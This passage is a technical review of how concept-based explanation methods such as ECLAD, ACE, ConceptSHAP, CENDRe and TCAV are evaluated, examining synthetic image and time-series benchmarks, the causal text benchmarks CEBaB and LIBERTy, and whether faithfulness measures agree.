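A concept counts as aligned if its nearest component is one that decides the class and the distance is below a threshold. Representation correctness is the negative of the aligned concepts' average distance, so the best value is 0. It doesn't penalise a method for missing a component, so a method that found the letter B perfectly but never found the A would still score 0.

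Importance correctness compares the sizes of the importance scores I:

importance correctness = (average |I| of aligned concepts − average |I| of the others) / largest |I|

The best importance correctness is 1, but a faithful explanation can score much lower. Suppose a network detects the letter B and classifies every image without one as an A. A faithful method assigns an importance of 1 to the B and 0 to the A, the plus sign and the background, so its importance correctness is (1 + 0)/2 − 0 = 0.5. A method that wrongly assigned the A an importance of 1 as well would score 1.

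### ECLAD against ACE and ConceptSHAP

Posada-Moreno and colleagues show the results in detail for one ResNet-34 trained on AB. ECLAD found separate concepts for the A, the B and the plus sign. ACE found the B and the plus sign but not the A, returned several random patches of background, and rated some of its concepts wrongly. ConceptSHAP found the B twice but not the A or the plus sign. It rated a concept on the B as unimportant and rated others that matched neither letter as important.

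ConceptSHAP isn't necessarily wrong to miss the A, because knowing whether there is a B is enough to recover the class. Rating the B as unimportant is harder to defend, although ConceptSHAP splits credit between duplicate concepts.

Over all 20 seeds, ECLAD's representation correctness was comparable to ACE's, and ConceptSHAP's was consistently worse. ACE did best where a component had a clear edge, such as the green B or the defects in photographs of leather. The paper reports in its list of findings that ECLAD had better importance correctness than the other two methods in all experiments, but in its detailed discussion it reports this only for most combinations of dataset and network. It shows the scores only as box plots, for three of the datasets, without numerical averages or spreads, so the size of ECLAD's lead is hard to judge.

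Some of that lead may come from how the researchers ran ACE. They took its activations from the average pooling layer near the end of the network. In four of the five architectures, this is the last hidden layer, where a single CAV can only give a TCAV score of 0 or 1. To compare ACE with the other methods, they converted its scores to 2 × TCAV − 1, which turns a neutral 0.5 into 0, and a score of 0 or 1 into −1 or 1, the maximum size. A plus sign with a tiny but steady effect would therefore look as important as the letter. Repeating the test with 50 CAVs helps only if the effect is positive for some CAVs and negative for others. This weakness comes partly from TCAV itself, but Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE at an earlier layer, where scores between 0 and 1 are possible.

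ACE also got less data, with 20 images per class against up to 200 for ECLAD. Ghorbani and colleagues had used 50.

The test also needs a concept map from every method, and ACE doesn't make one. Posada-Moreno and colleagues cut each test image into segments, ran every segment through the network and marked those that matched the concept's CAV. The resulting map depends on the segments as well as the concept, which could help or hurt ACE, because segments follow sharp edges well but can't outline the missing side of a C. For ConceptSHAP, they enlarged the grid of concept scores and marked everything above its average, a threshold that worked well compared with the fixed ones they tried. They report no such comparison for ACE's added step. They checked the distance measure by shifting letter-shaped masks apart. The measure kept rising after the masks stopped overlapping, while three standard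 measures of overlap no longer changed.

### ConceptSHAP on time series

Later work extended the comparison to networks that classify time series, such as sensor readings. It builds on a version of ECLAD's importance score that needs less computation, which *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduced for industrial images. To compute the new score, the method combines all the differences between the logits into one number, takes that number's gradient with respect to the pixels and adds up the gradient's size within the concept map. The researchers checked it by comparing the concepts with the cues that human experts use, for example to find punctures in a textile, rather than with planted answers.

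*Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2025) adapts ECLAD by computing one descriptor for each time step, keeping the gradient's sign and scoring each input channel separately. A negative score means a concept brings the logits closer together. The paper compares ECLAD-ts with ECLAD, ConceptSHAP and MultiVISION, which clusters the stretches of input that strongly activate single neurons.

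They used three synthetic datasets, three architectures (InceptionTime, ResNet18 and DenseNet121) and ten seeds. Every network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the validation data. In the first dataset, one class contained a planted pattern and the other only background. ECLAD and ECLAD-ts had the best representation correctness. ConceptSHAP found important concepts in InceptionTime but was inconsistent on the other two architectures.

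Even the success with InceptionTime is doubtful. Holzapfel and colleagues counted "uninterrupted background" as a component, because a network can solve the task by checking that nothing interrupts the background. For one class, ConceptSHAP's maps often covered the whole series. A map that covers a whole series without the pattern matches the background component perfectly, even if ConceptSHAP has located nothing.

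Its importance scores also failed to stabilize for several seeds and numbers of concepts. Holzapfel and colleagues explain that one concept is enough for such a simple task. If all the concepts carry the same information, leaving one out does not reduce accuracy once ConceptSHAP has retrained its map. The exact Shapley values would then be equal, because the first concept added accounts for all the accuracy and every concept is equally likely to be first. The estimates may still differ, because Holzapfel and colleagues used only 20 rounds of random sampling, compared with 1,000 samples in the ECLAD study. If each round is one random order of ten identical concepts, each concept comes first twice on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3. Much of the difference between the scores would then be sampling noise, which more rounds would reduce.

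On the second dataset, which contrasted upward and downward bumps, ConceptSHAP and MultiVISION never matched a component, so both always received the fixed penalty of −0.2. On the third, which had two input channels, only ECLAD-ts matched any components, but it was also the only method that could assign a concept to a channel. ECLAD found the same concepts at the right times. ECLAD-ts had the highest importance correctness on all three datasets, though the averages were similar on the first. These results also appear only as box plots.

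### A ranking that reverses

The same three researchers, Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026), published exact figures with a newer method in *CENDRe* and also replaced both measures. CENDRe first makes 50 small clusters of descriptors and then merges them, so the user doesn't have to choose the number of concepts. It draws a concept map from the gradient of the concept's presence with respect to the input. It can also pass this gradient through a Fourier transform to show which frequencies a concept depends on. One variant merges clusters by how well separated they are (silhouette), another by density (HDBSCAN), and a third uses ordinary k-means with a fixed number of concepts.

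The new measures use no threshold. The alignment of a concept with a component is the share of the concept map that falls inside the component's mask. Representation correctness is the alignment of the best-aligned concept for each component, averaged over components, so missing a component now lowers the score. Importance correctness is the average alignment of the concepts, weighted by importance. The absence of each shape also counts as a component, with a mask covering every place where the shape is missing.

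The main comparison covers nine datasets with squares, triangles and circles hidden in noisy waves. Training three architectures with 11 seeds each on every dataset gives 297 networks. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | Representation correctness | Importance correctness |
|---|---|---|
| ECLAD-ts | 0.741 (0.091) | 0.556 (0.262) |
| CENDRe, k-means | 0.704 (0.084) | 0.658 (0.134) |
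| CENDRe, silhouette | 0.651 (0.078) | 0.792 (0.110) |
| CENDRe, HDBSCAN | 0.633 (0.082) | 0.858 (0.107) |
| MultiVISION | 0.525 (0.077) | 0.722 (0.105) |

ECLAD-ts and the three CENDRe variants rank in exactly the opposite order on the two measures. With MultiVISION included, the Spearman correlation between the measures is −0.7. The comparison did not include ACE or ConceptSHAP.

Part of ECLAD-ts's lead on representation comes from how Holzapfel and colleagues chose the number of concepts. They ran ECLAD-ts, MultiVISION and the k-means variant with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 concepts and kept the run with the best representation correctness, which a user without planted answers couldn't do. They ran the other two CENDRe variants only once each. ECLAD-ts clearly beats the k-means variant on only one architecture, InceptionTime. On DenseNet and ResNet, the difference isn't statistically significant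 (p = 0.71 and 0.10).

The HDBSCAN variant led on importance, but it found no concepts in 11 of the 297 runs, and the averages leave these runs out. In the two shape datasets where Holzapfel and colleagues varied the number of small clusters, its importance correctness collapsed above a few hundred clusters. They recommend the silhouette variant, which is hardly affected by this number. In their sensitivity test, the number of small clusters explained about 2 per cent of the variance in the silhouette variant's representation correctness, while the random seed explained 70 per cent, so a comparison based on a single trained network would be unreliable.

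### What an even map would score

A method whose concept maps contain no information could have a higher importance correctness than any method in the table. Suppose every map is equally bright over the whole series. A shape covers 40 of the 400 time steps, so 90 per cent of the map falls where the square is absent in a series with a square, and all of it does in a series without one. If half the series contain a square, the map's alignment with "no square" is 0.95. The method's importance correctness would then also be 0.95, whatever importance it gave the maps.

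The same map would score roughly 0.5 for representation, because it matches the absences almost perfectly but hardly matches the shapes. MultiVISION scored close to that, at 0.525, and Holzapfel and colleagues saw no coherent pattern in its concepts, yet it beat ECLAD-ts on importance. High importance correctness is therefore weak evidence that a method has found what matters, unless its representation correctness is also well above 0.5.

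The frequency experiments raise the same problem. Holzapfel and colleagues planted narrow frequency bands and tested only CENDRe. The silhouette variant averaged 0.510 for representation, about what a map spread evenly would score, although its example maps were concentrated in the planted bands.

The low importance correctness of ECLAD-ts may also have a technical cause. The published formula multiplies each concept's importance by its alignment, then divides the sum of these products by the sum of the absolute importances. ECLAD-ts can give negative importances, unlike CENDRe. Two perfectly aligned concepts with importances of 1 and −0.5 would therefore score 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 instead of 1. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers took absolute values first. If they didn't, some of the gap between 0.556 and 0.858 comes from this difference in sign, which might also explain why ECLAD-ts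 has by far the largest spread.

### Does the network use the planted cue?

All these scores depend on the assumption that the network relies on the planted components. Posada-Moreno and colleagues state this assumption and try to make it plausible by keeping the tasks simple, balancing the distracting symbols between the classes, training each network until it stops improving and repeating the training many times. In AB, the letters differ in both shape and texture, so the important pixels are the same whether the network uses shape or texture. These precautions don't rule out a network that checks only for the B.

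A match in location also doesn't show what the concept represents. In colorGB, only the colour determines the class, but a map that covers the blue letter counts as correct whether the concept represents "blue" or the letter's shape.

In the ECLAD-ts study, Holzapfel and colleagues warn that the components "cannot be considered equivalent to a ground truth". They argue that a network with perfect accuracy and as many components as classes must use at least all but one of them. They also report networks that relied mainly on the uninterrupted background instead of the planted pattern. But their evidence for this comes from the same concepts and importance scores they were testing. The ECLAD-ts score also adds up the gradient over all of a concept's time steps, which can favour long concepts such as the background. The CENDRe study suggests that its method scores lower on representation because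 the networks use only part of each shape, such as the corners of a square, and CENDRe marks only that part. The corners do stand out in CENDRe's maps, but again nobody separately tested whether they are what the networks respond to.

None of the three studies reports removing a component and recording the change in the logit. That would be easy with images drawn by a program. Redrawing AB images without the A, and then without the B, would show whether the network needs both letters. Researchers could then compare the explanations with the measured effects instead of the designer's intentions. Kim and colleagues came closer to this by testing their networks on pictures without captions, and De Santis and colleagues by adding misleading tags.

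### Contests run by the contestants

Posada-Moreno and Trimpe co-wrote all three comparisons, and each time their newest method came first on importance. The researchers' own method also won on Yeh and colleagues' shapes and De Santis and colleagues' tags. Researchers know their own method best and tend to design tests around the problem it solves, as with the two-channel data for ECLAD-ts, so these results don't mean that anyone rigged a test.

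Comparing the methods also requires adding whatever some of them lack. ACE needed a way to locate its concepts. In 2025, Holzapfel and colleagues derived an importance score for MultiVISION from how often a concept occurs in each class.

The CENDRe study has the best safeguards of the three. It reports every average with its spread, tests differences for significance, counts failed runs and includes a measure on which the new method does worse. Its code is public, as are the code and datasets of the original ECLAD study, so another group could rerun the comparisons with better settings for ACE and ConceptSHAP.

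A rerun would also need to choose one definition of importance correctness. ECLAD-ts scored higher than MultiVISION on this measure in 2025 and lower in 2026, after both the datasets and the definition had changed. The new definition alone could explain the reversal, because background concepts that could count as errors under the old definition raise the score under the new one.

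## Comparing concept scores with causal effects in text (CEBaB and LIBERTy)

The ECLAD and CENDRe studies assumed that the networks relied on the planted components. Researchers can avoid that assumption by changing a concept in the input and measuring how the output changes. This is fairly practical in text, because a person or a language model can rewrite a restaurant review so that the food is bad instead of good. Two benchmarks, *CEBaB* and *LIBERTy*, compare concept explanations with effects measured this way, and ConceptSHAP did badly on both.

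### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the quantity that both benchmarks use. They give the example of a bicycle classifier and a set of pictures in which cars and bicycles often appear together. Its score for "bicycle" will be higher on pictures with cars, even if it ignores cars completely. To find out whether cars matter, you have to edit them out and leave the bicycles alone. The causal concept effect of a concept C on a model f is

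CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

E is the average over inputs x, and do(C = 1) means that the experimenter puts the concept into every input instead of selecting the inputs that already have it.

Goyal and colleagues compared TCAV scores with exact causal effects on two image classification tasks. In the first, the network distinguished horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was the colour red. In the second, it distinguished bathrooms from showers, and the concept was an object pasted into the image. They varied how often the concept appeared in each class.

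| Images | Share of each class with the concept | Causal effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Rooms | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overestimates the concept's importance. This is partly because the scales differ: a TCAV score is neutral at 0.5, while the causal effect is a change in probability, which is neutral at 0. Within each kind of image, the networks rank in the same order in both columns, apart from one tie. The first row is harder to explain this way, because colour has a TCAV score of 0.76 in a network whose output doesn't change with colour. The logit may still have moved slightly,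 as it may have with Schrouff and colleagues' bars.

### A job applicant's statement

An average effect can be zero even when the concept matters for every input, as in the exclusive-or network. Both benchmarks therefore also use the individual causal concept effect. This is the change in the model's output for one input when one concept changes and everything the concept doesn't cause stays the same.

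One of the texts in *LIBERTy* is the personal statement of a 41-year-old Black woman who works in digital marketing. She has a high-school education and nine years of experience. Suppose we want to know how her gender affects a model that screens job applicants. Changing "woman" to "man" may not be enough, because gender may have influenced other things in her life. The benchmark's causal model includes this rule:

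education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + chance, rounded to a whole number

Each concept has a numerical code, and hers are 0 for race, 1 for age group and 0 for gender. If her chance term is 0, the result is 0.4, which rounds to 0 (high school). If she were a man, her gender code would be 1 and the result would be 0.8, which rounds to 1 (a bachelor's degree). Her race, age and chance term would stay the same, because gender doesn't cause them. The rule is simplified and isn't meant to describe real applicants.

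The model's probabilities in this table are invented.

| Version of the statement | Not recommended | Potential hire | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gender changed, along with its consequences | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Only the words about gender changed | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

The individual effect of gender is the second row minus the first, or (−0.20, +0.10, +0.10). Nearly all of it comes through education, since the direct effect, from the words about gender alone, is (−0.02, +0.01, +0.01). Checking whether the model reacts to the word "woman" requires the direct effect, while comparing how men and women fare overall requires the total effect. An explanation could be accurate about one and badly wrong about the other.

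### Restaurant reviews edited by hand

In *CEBaB* (2022), crowd workers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews to change one aspect and keep the rest the same. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and an edit could make an aspect positive, negative or absent. Five workers then labelled each text, and in 99 per cent of the edits the majority label matched the intended one. The collection has 15,089 texts, including the edits.

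The measured effect is the difference between a model's outputs on two versions of the same review. The researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict star ratings. Changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and changing the noise from bad to good raised it by 0.75.

The researchers tested six explanation methods against a simple matching baseline. If a review praises the food and complains about the waiter, the baseline estimates the effect of bad food by finding another customer's review that complains about both, and subtracting the model's output on the first review from its output on the second. The table gives the errors for BERT with five rating classes. "Random" is the difference between two random sets of probabilities.

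| Method | Error in direction | Error in size |
|---|---|---|
| Matching baseline | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| INLP (erases the concept from the activations) | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| S-Learner (predicts the output from concept labels) | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Difference between average outputs | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM (retrains the model to ignore the concept) | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 |
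| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 |

No method beat the baseline on size, and only INLP matched it on direction. But S-Learner had a lower error than the baseline (0.74 against 0.81) on a measure that combines the two.

TCAV's direction error, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the estimated and measured effects, was between 0.99 and 1.02 for all four models and all three versions of the rating task. This poor result may come mostly from the set-up. The researchers point out that TCAV and ConceptSHAP don't receive the direction of the change. If a method gives the same estimate whether the food gets better or worse, but the measured effects are opposite, the two cosines cancel out and the average error is exactly 1, however good the CAV is. ConceptSHAP's errors, which reached 1.21, need another explanation, which the researchers don't give.

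Comparing sizes also suits TCAV poorly, because a sensitivity is a rate of change and need not equal the amount of change. For BERT, TCAV's error in size (0.78) is nearly as large as the distance between its estimate and the measured effect (0.82). An estimate close to zero would produce this pattern. With two rating classes, the figures are 0.30 and 0.31. TCAV's size error is then lower than the random estimate's (0.52), but probably only because the true effects are smaller.

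The benchmark is limited by its short reviews and its reliance on hand edits, each of which is one person's guess at what the customer would have written. In 176 pairs of edits, two people edited the same review with the same goal. The ratings in most pairs were within one star of each other, so the guesses add some noise to the reference effects.

### Texts written from a causal model

*LIBERTy*, published in January 2026, replaces hand editing with an explicit causal model, which sets the value of every concept by rules like the one for education. The language model GPT-4o writes a text from these values, a persona (such as the applicant's motivation and an anecdote) and a template that gives the outline. To make the counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, recalculate whatever depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona, template and chance terms.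 GPT-4o always picks the most likely next word, which keeps random variation in its writing out of the measured effect.

| Dataset | Text | What the explained model predicts | Concepts | Pairs of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No, verbal or physical violence | 7 | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 7 | 932 |
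| CV screening | Personal statement | Quality of the applicant, in three levels | 8 | 998 |

The researchers explained five models. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5 for each task, and gave Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o only instructions. They tested eight explanation methods: five forms of matching, LEACE, counterfactual generation and ConceptSHAP. LEACE erases a concept from the activations, while counterfactual generation uses the language model Gemini to edit the text. ConceptSHAP used concept directions from the linear classifiers that TCAV uses.

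### Error distance and order-faithfulness

The benchmark scores a local explanation in two ways. One is error distance, which averages the cosine distance between the estimated and measured effects, the straight-line distance between them, and the difference between their lengths. A perfect explanation scores 0. Suppose an explanation estimates the effect of the applicant's gender as (−0.30, +0.20, +0.10), and the measured effect is (−0.20, +0.10, +0.10). The three numbers are 0.02, 0.14 and 0.13, so the error distance is about 0.10.

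Order-faithfulness checks, for each class, whether an explanation correctly identifies which of two changes to the same text raises the probability more. Suppose more work experience has a measured effect of (−0.10, −0.10, +0.20), while the explanation gives (−0.10, +0.10, 0).

| Effect of gender minus effect of experience | Not recommended | Potential hire | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | −0.10 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
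| According to the explanation | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Same sign? | Yes | Yes | No |

The order-faithfulness is 2/3, where 1 is the best possible value and guessing gives about 0.5. Because only the signs count, the measure also works for scores that aren't changes in probability, such as ConceptSHAP.

### Matching does best on single texts

These are the averages for local explanations over all datasets and models. The exception is LEACE, which the researchers could apply only to disease detection and the three trained models.

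| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a model trained for the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by a general sentence model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by an untrained-for-the-task DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactual generation | 0.55 | 0.49 |
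| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method trains a DeBERTa model on the task and uses its activations to find the three most similar texts with the desired concept value. One of the five explained models is also a DeBERTa trained on the task, which gives the method an advantage. The method scored 0.16 and 0.88 on that model, but only 0.48 and 0.70 on GPT-4o. It still had the lowest average error for GPT-4o, with the runner-up at 0.52.

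Counterfactual generation was the best method, ahead of matching, when Gat and colleagues tested it on CEBaB in 2023. *LIBERTy* attributes the reversal to how people wrote CEBaB's references. Crowd workers changed a few words, much as a language model does when asked to edit a text. In *LIBERTy*, GPT-4o rewrites the whole text, so the reference can differ from the original in many places.

In the published example of the marketing applicant, her socioeconomic background changes from low to medium, but the new statement also mentions leading teams, which the original doesn't. If that mention changes the screening model's output, the benchmark counts the change as an effect of her background. This follows from the definition, since GPT-4o is part of the process that turns concepts into text, but a careful edit of the original statement would not capture this effect.

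Ties may also have lowered the order-faithfulness of counterfactual generation, which was 0.10 for Llama-3.1 on disease detection, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. If two edits both leave the model's output unchanged, the difference between their estimated effects is zero, which matches neither a positive nor a negative difference.

### ConceptSHAP's rankings

The researchers tested ConceptSHAP only as a global explanation. To build the reference ranking of concepts, they averaged the effect of each concept change over the texts, took absolute values, summed them over the classes, and averaged the sums over the possible changes to each concept. Global order-faithfulness is the share of concept pairs that an explanation ranks in the same order as the reference.

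| Dataset | ConceptSHAP, DeBERTa | ConceptSHAP, T5 | ConceptSHAP, Qwen-2.5 | Best local method, average for the same models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | 0.381 | 0.333 | 0.619 | 0.921 |
| Disease detection | 0.524 | 0.190 | 0.286 | 0.857 |
| CV screening | 0.536 | 0.500 | 0.357 | 0.845 |

ConceptSHAP averages 0.444, 0.333 and 0.464 (printed as 0.448 in the paper) on the three datasets. Over all nine rankings, it orders 88 of 210 pairs correctly, or 42 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Its lowest score is for T5 on disease detection, where it orders only 4 of 21 pairs correctly. A random ranking does that badly about once in 29 tries, so one such result among nine is not very surprising. The results give no evidence that ConceptSHAP is better than guessing, though they don't show that it is worse.

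The test doesn't show whether the concept directions or the formula caused the failure. A ranking by TCAV score from the same directions would have helped to separate the two, but the researchers don't report one. The directions may be at fault because a concept such as race has four values in these datasets, which a single direction may represent poorly. The formula may be at fault because ConceptSHAP divides up accuracy, whereas the reference ranking measures changes in probability. Qwen-2.5 classified only 49 per cent of the CVs correctly, with three classes to choose from, so there was little accuracy above chance to divide.

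### Agreeing on the wrong concept

The researchers also published the top three concepts for selected cases. Two of these cases include ConceptSHAP.

| Source of the ranking | Disease detection, DeBERTa | Workplace violence, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effects | Light sensitivity, facial pain, dizziness | Gender, department, age |
| Matching by a trained model | Light sensitivity, dizziness, facial pain | Gender, seniority, age |
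| Counterfactual generation | Weakness, dizziness, light sensitivity | Gender, age, race |
| ConceptSHAP | Dizziness, nasal congestion, weakness | Gender, race, seniority |

For disease detection, ConceptSHAP and counterfactual generation agree on dizziness and weakness, but only dizziness is among the three concepts with the largest measured effects. For workplace violence, they agree on gender and race, but only gender is in the measured top three. In both cases, ConceptSHAP shares two concepts with counterfactual generation and only one with the measured effects. A user who trusted the concepts the two methods agree on would have been wrong about one of them each time. ConceptSHAP and the best matching method also agree on seniority for workplace violence, which isn't in the measured top three either.

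The two mistakes aren't equally serious. By average size of effect on single texts, weakness ranks fourth for DeBERTa (0.415, compared with 0.505 for dizziness), and race ranks fifth for Qwen-2.5 (0.691, compared with 1.045 for age).

The methods in these examples could agree by chance, since two random lists of three concepts out of seven share at least two concepts 37 per cent of the time. The examples are also just two cells of a larger table, which covers only three of the 15 combinations of dataset and model. They show that different methods can agree on a wrong concept, but not how often they do.

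### Objections to the reference effects

The most obvious objection to *LIBERTy* is that a language model wrote all the texts. Thirteen people rated a sample, giving it 4.79 out of 5 for coherence and 4.85 for fluency. They found 94.2 per cent of the concept values in the texts, but only 84.7 per cent in the CVs, so some changes to a CV concept may barely have changed the text. The researchers also argue that the texts don't need to be realistic, because faithfulness depends only on the explained model, whose responses to synthetic text can be measured just as they can for human text.

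That reply justifies calling the measured effects correct for these texts, but it doesn't show that the same explanation methods would do best on other texts. The reversal for counterfactual generation suggests that the way a benchmark produces its counterfactuals can change how the methods rank.

LIBERTy gives a similar reply to the charge that its causal model is unrealistic: it aims to measure what influences the explained model, not what influences hiring or illness. Its results support this distinction, because the explained models often depart from the rules behind the data. Work experience has an effect of 0.866 on an applicant's quality in the causal model but only 0.285 on DeBERTa's prediction. An explanation that reproduced the causal model would therefore overstate how much DeBERTa uses experience.

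The explained models are a weaker point because they all date from 2024 or earlier and ConceptSHAP was tested only on the three trained ones. The largest of these has 1.5 billion parameters, so ConceptSHAP's failure on them is limited evidence that it would fail on much larger models, whose layers may represent the same concepts more clearly. The code is public, so other researchers can repeat the test on newer models with accessible activations.

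The reference ranking also measures only one kind of importance. It uses total effects, so the effect of gender includes its effect through education, whereas a step along a "gender" CAV needn't change education. It also averages effects over texts before taking absolute values, so opposite effects cancel out, as in the exclusive-or network. ConceptSHAP could disagree with this ranking for legitimate reasons, but the researchers don't show that those reasons explain its low scores.

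### Whether measures of faithfulness agree

Measures that evaluate explanations can conflict, as explanations can. In CEBaB's results for BERT, TCAV scores better than ConceptSHAP on direction but worse on size. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, examined such measures with methods psychologists use to check questionnaires. They asked whether a measure is reliable, meaning it gives similar results when repeated or applied to other data, and valid, meaning it measures what it should.

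They used 200 concepts from the third layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Half were single neurons and half came from a sparse autoencoder. Their faithfulness measures change the activations in one of two ways, either by a tiny step along the concept direction or by removing the concept completely:

h′ = h − (v · h / v · v) v

Here h is the list of activations and v is the concept direction. They record the change in the model's error, in all its output probabilities, or in the logit of one word (either the predicted or the correct one). They measure a concept's readability by how similar in meaning the words that activate it most are.

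Li and colleagues required a reliability of at least 0.9, and four measures failed. A readability score that relies on GPT-4 varied too much when the test was repeated. Two readability measures that count how often words occur together gave inconsistent results on different parts of the data, as did the faithfulness measure that combines a tiny step with the change in error.

The remaining faithfulness measures agreed only moderately, with an average Kendall's tau of around 0.5. If there are no ties, two measures with that tau rank about a quarter of concept pairs in opposite orders. Measures that changed the activations in the same way, or recorded the same kind of output, agreed more closely, so some of the agreement comes from similarities in how the measures are built. Researchers who pick different measures could easily reach different conclusions about which concepts are faithful.

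Faithfulness was nearly unrelated to readability, with correlations between 0 and 0.3, so a concept that people find easy to name is not much more likely to affect the model's output. The three human raters agreed with one another about readability, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.79. The best automatic measure of the words that activate a concept correlated with their ratings at 0.56.

The pattern was similar in two other layers of Pythia-70M and in one layer of GPT-2, another small model, but Li and colleagues didn't test large models. They also report that a TCAV direction scored higher than the neurons and the sparse autoencoder on both faithfulness and readability. But they compared only one TCAV direction, trained on harmful questions, with the averages of 100 randomly chosen concepts of each of the other kinds, so the result is weak evidence about CAVs in general. Like concept deletion,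 all the faithfulness measures change the activations along the concept's own direction rather than changing the text, so a CAV that mixes two concepts could score well on all of them.
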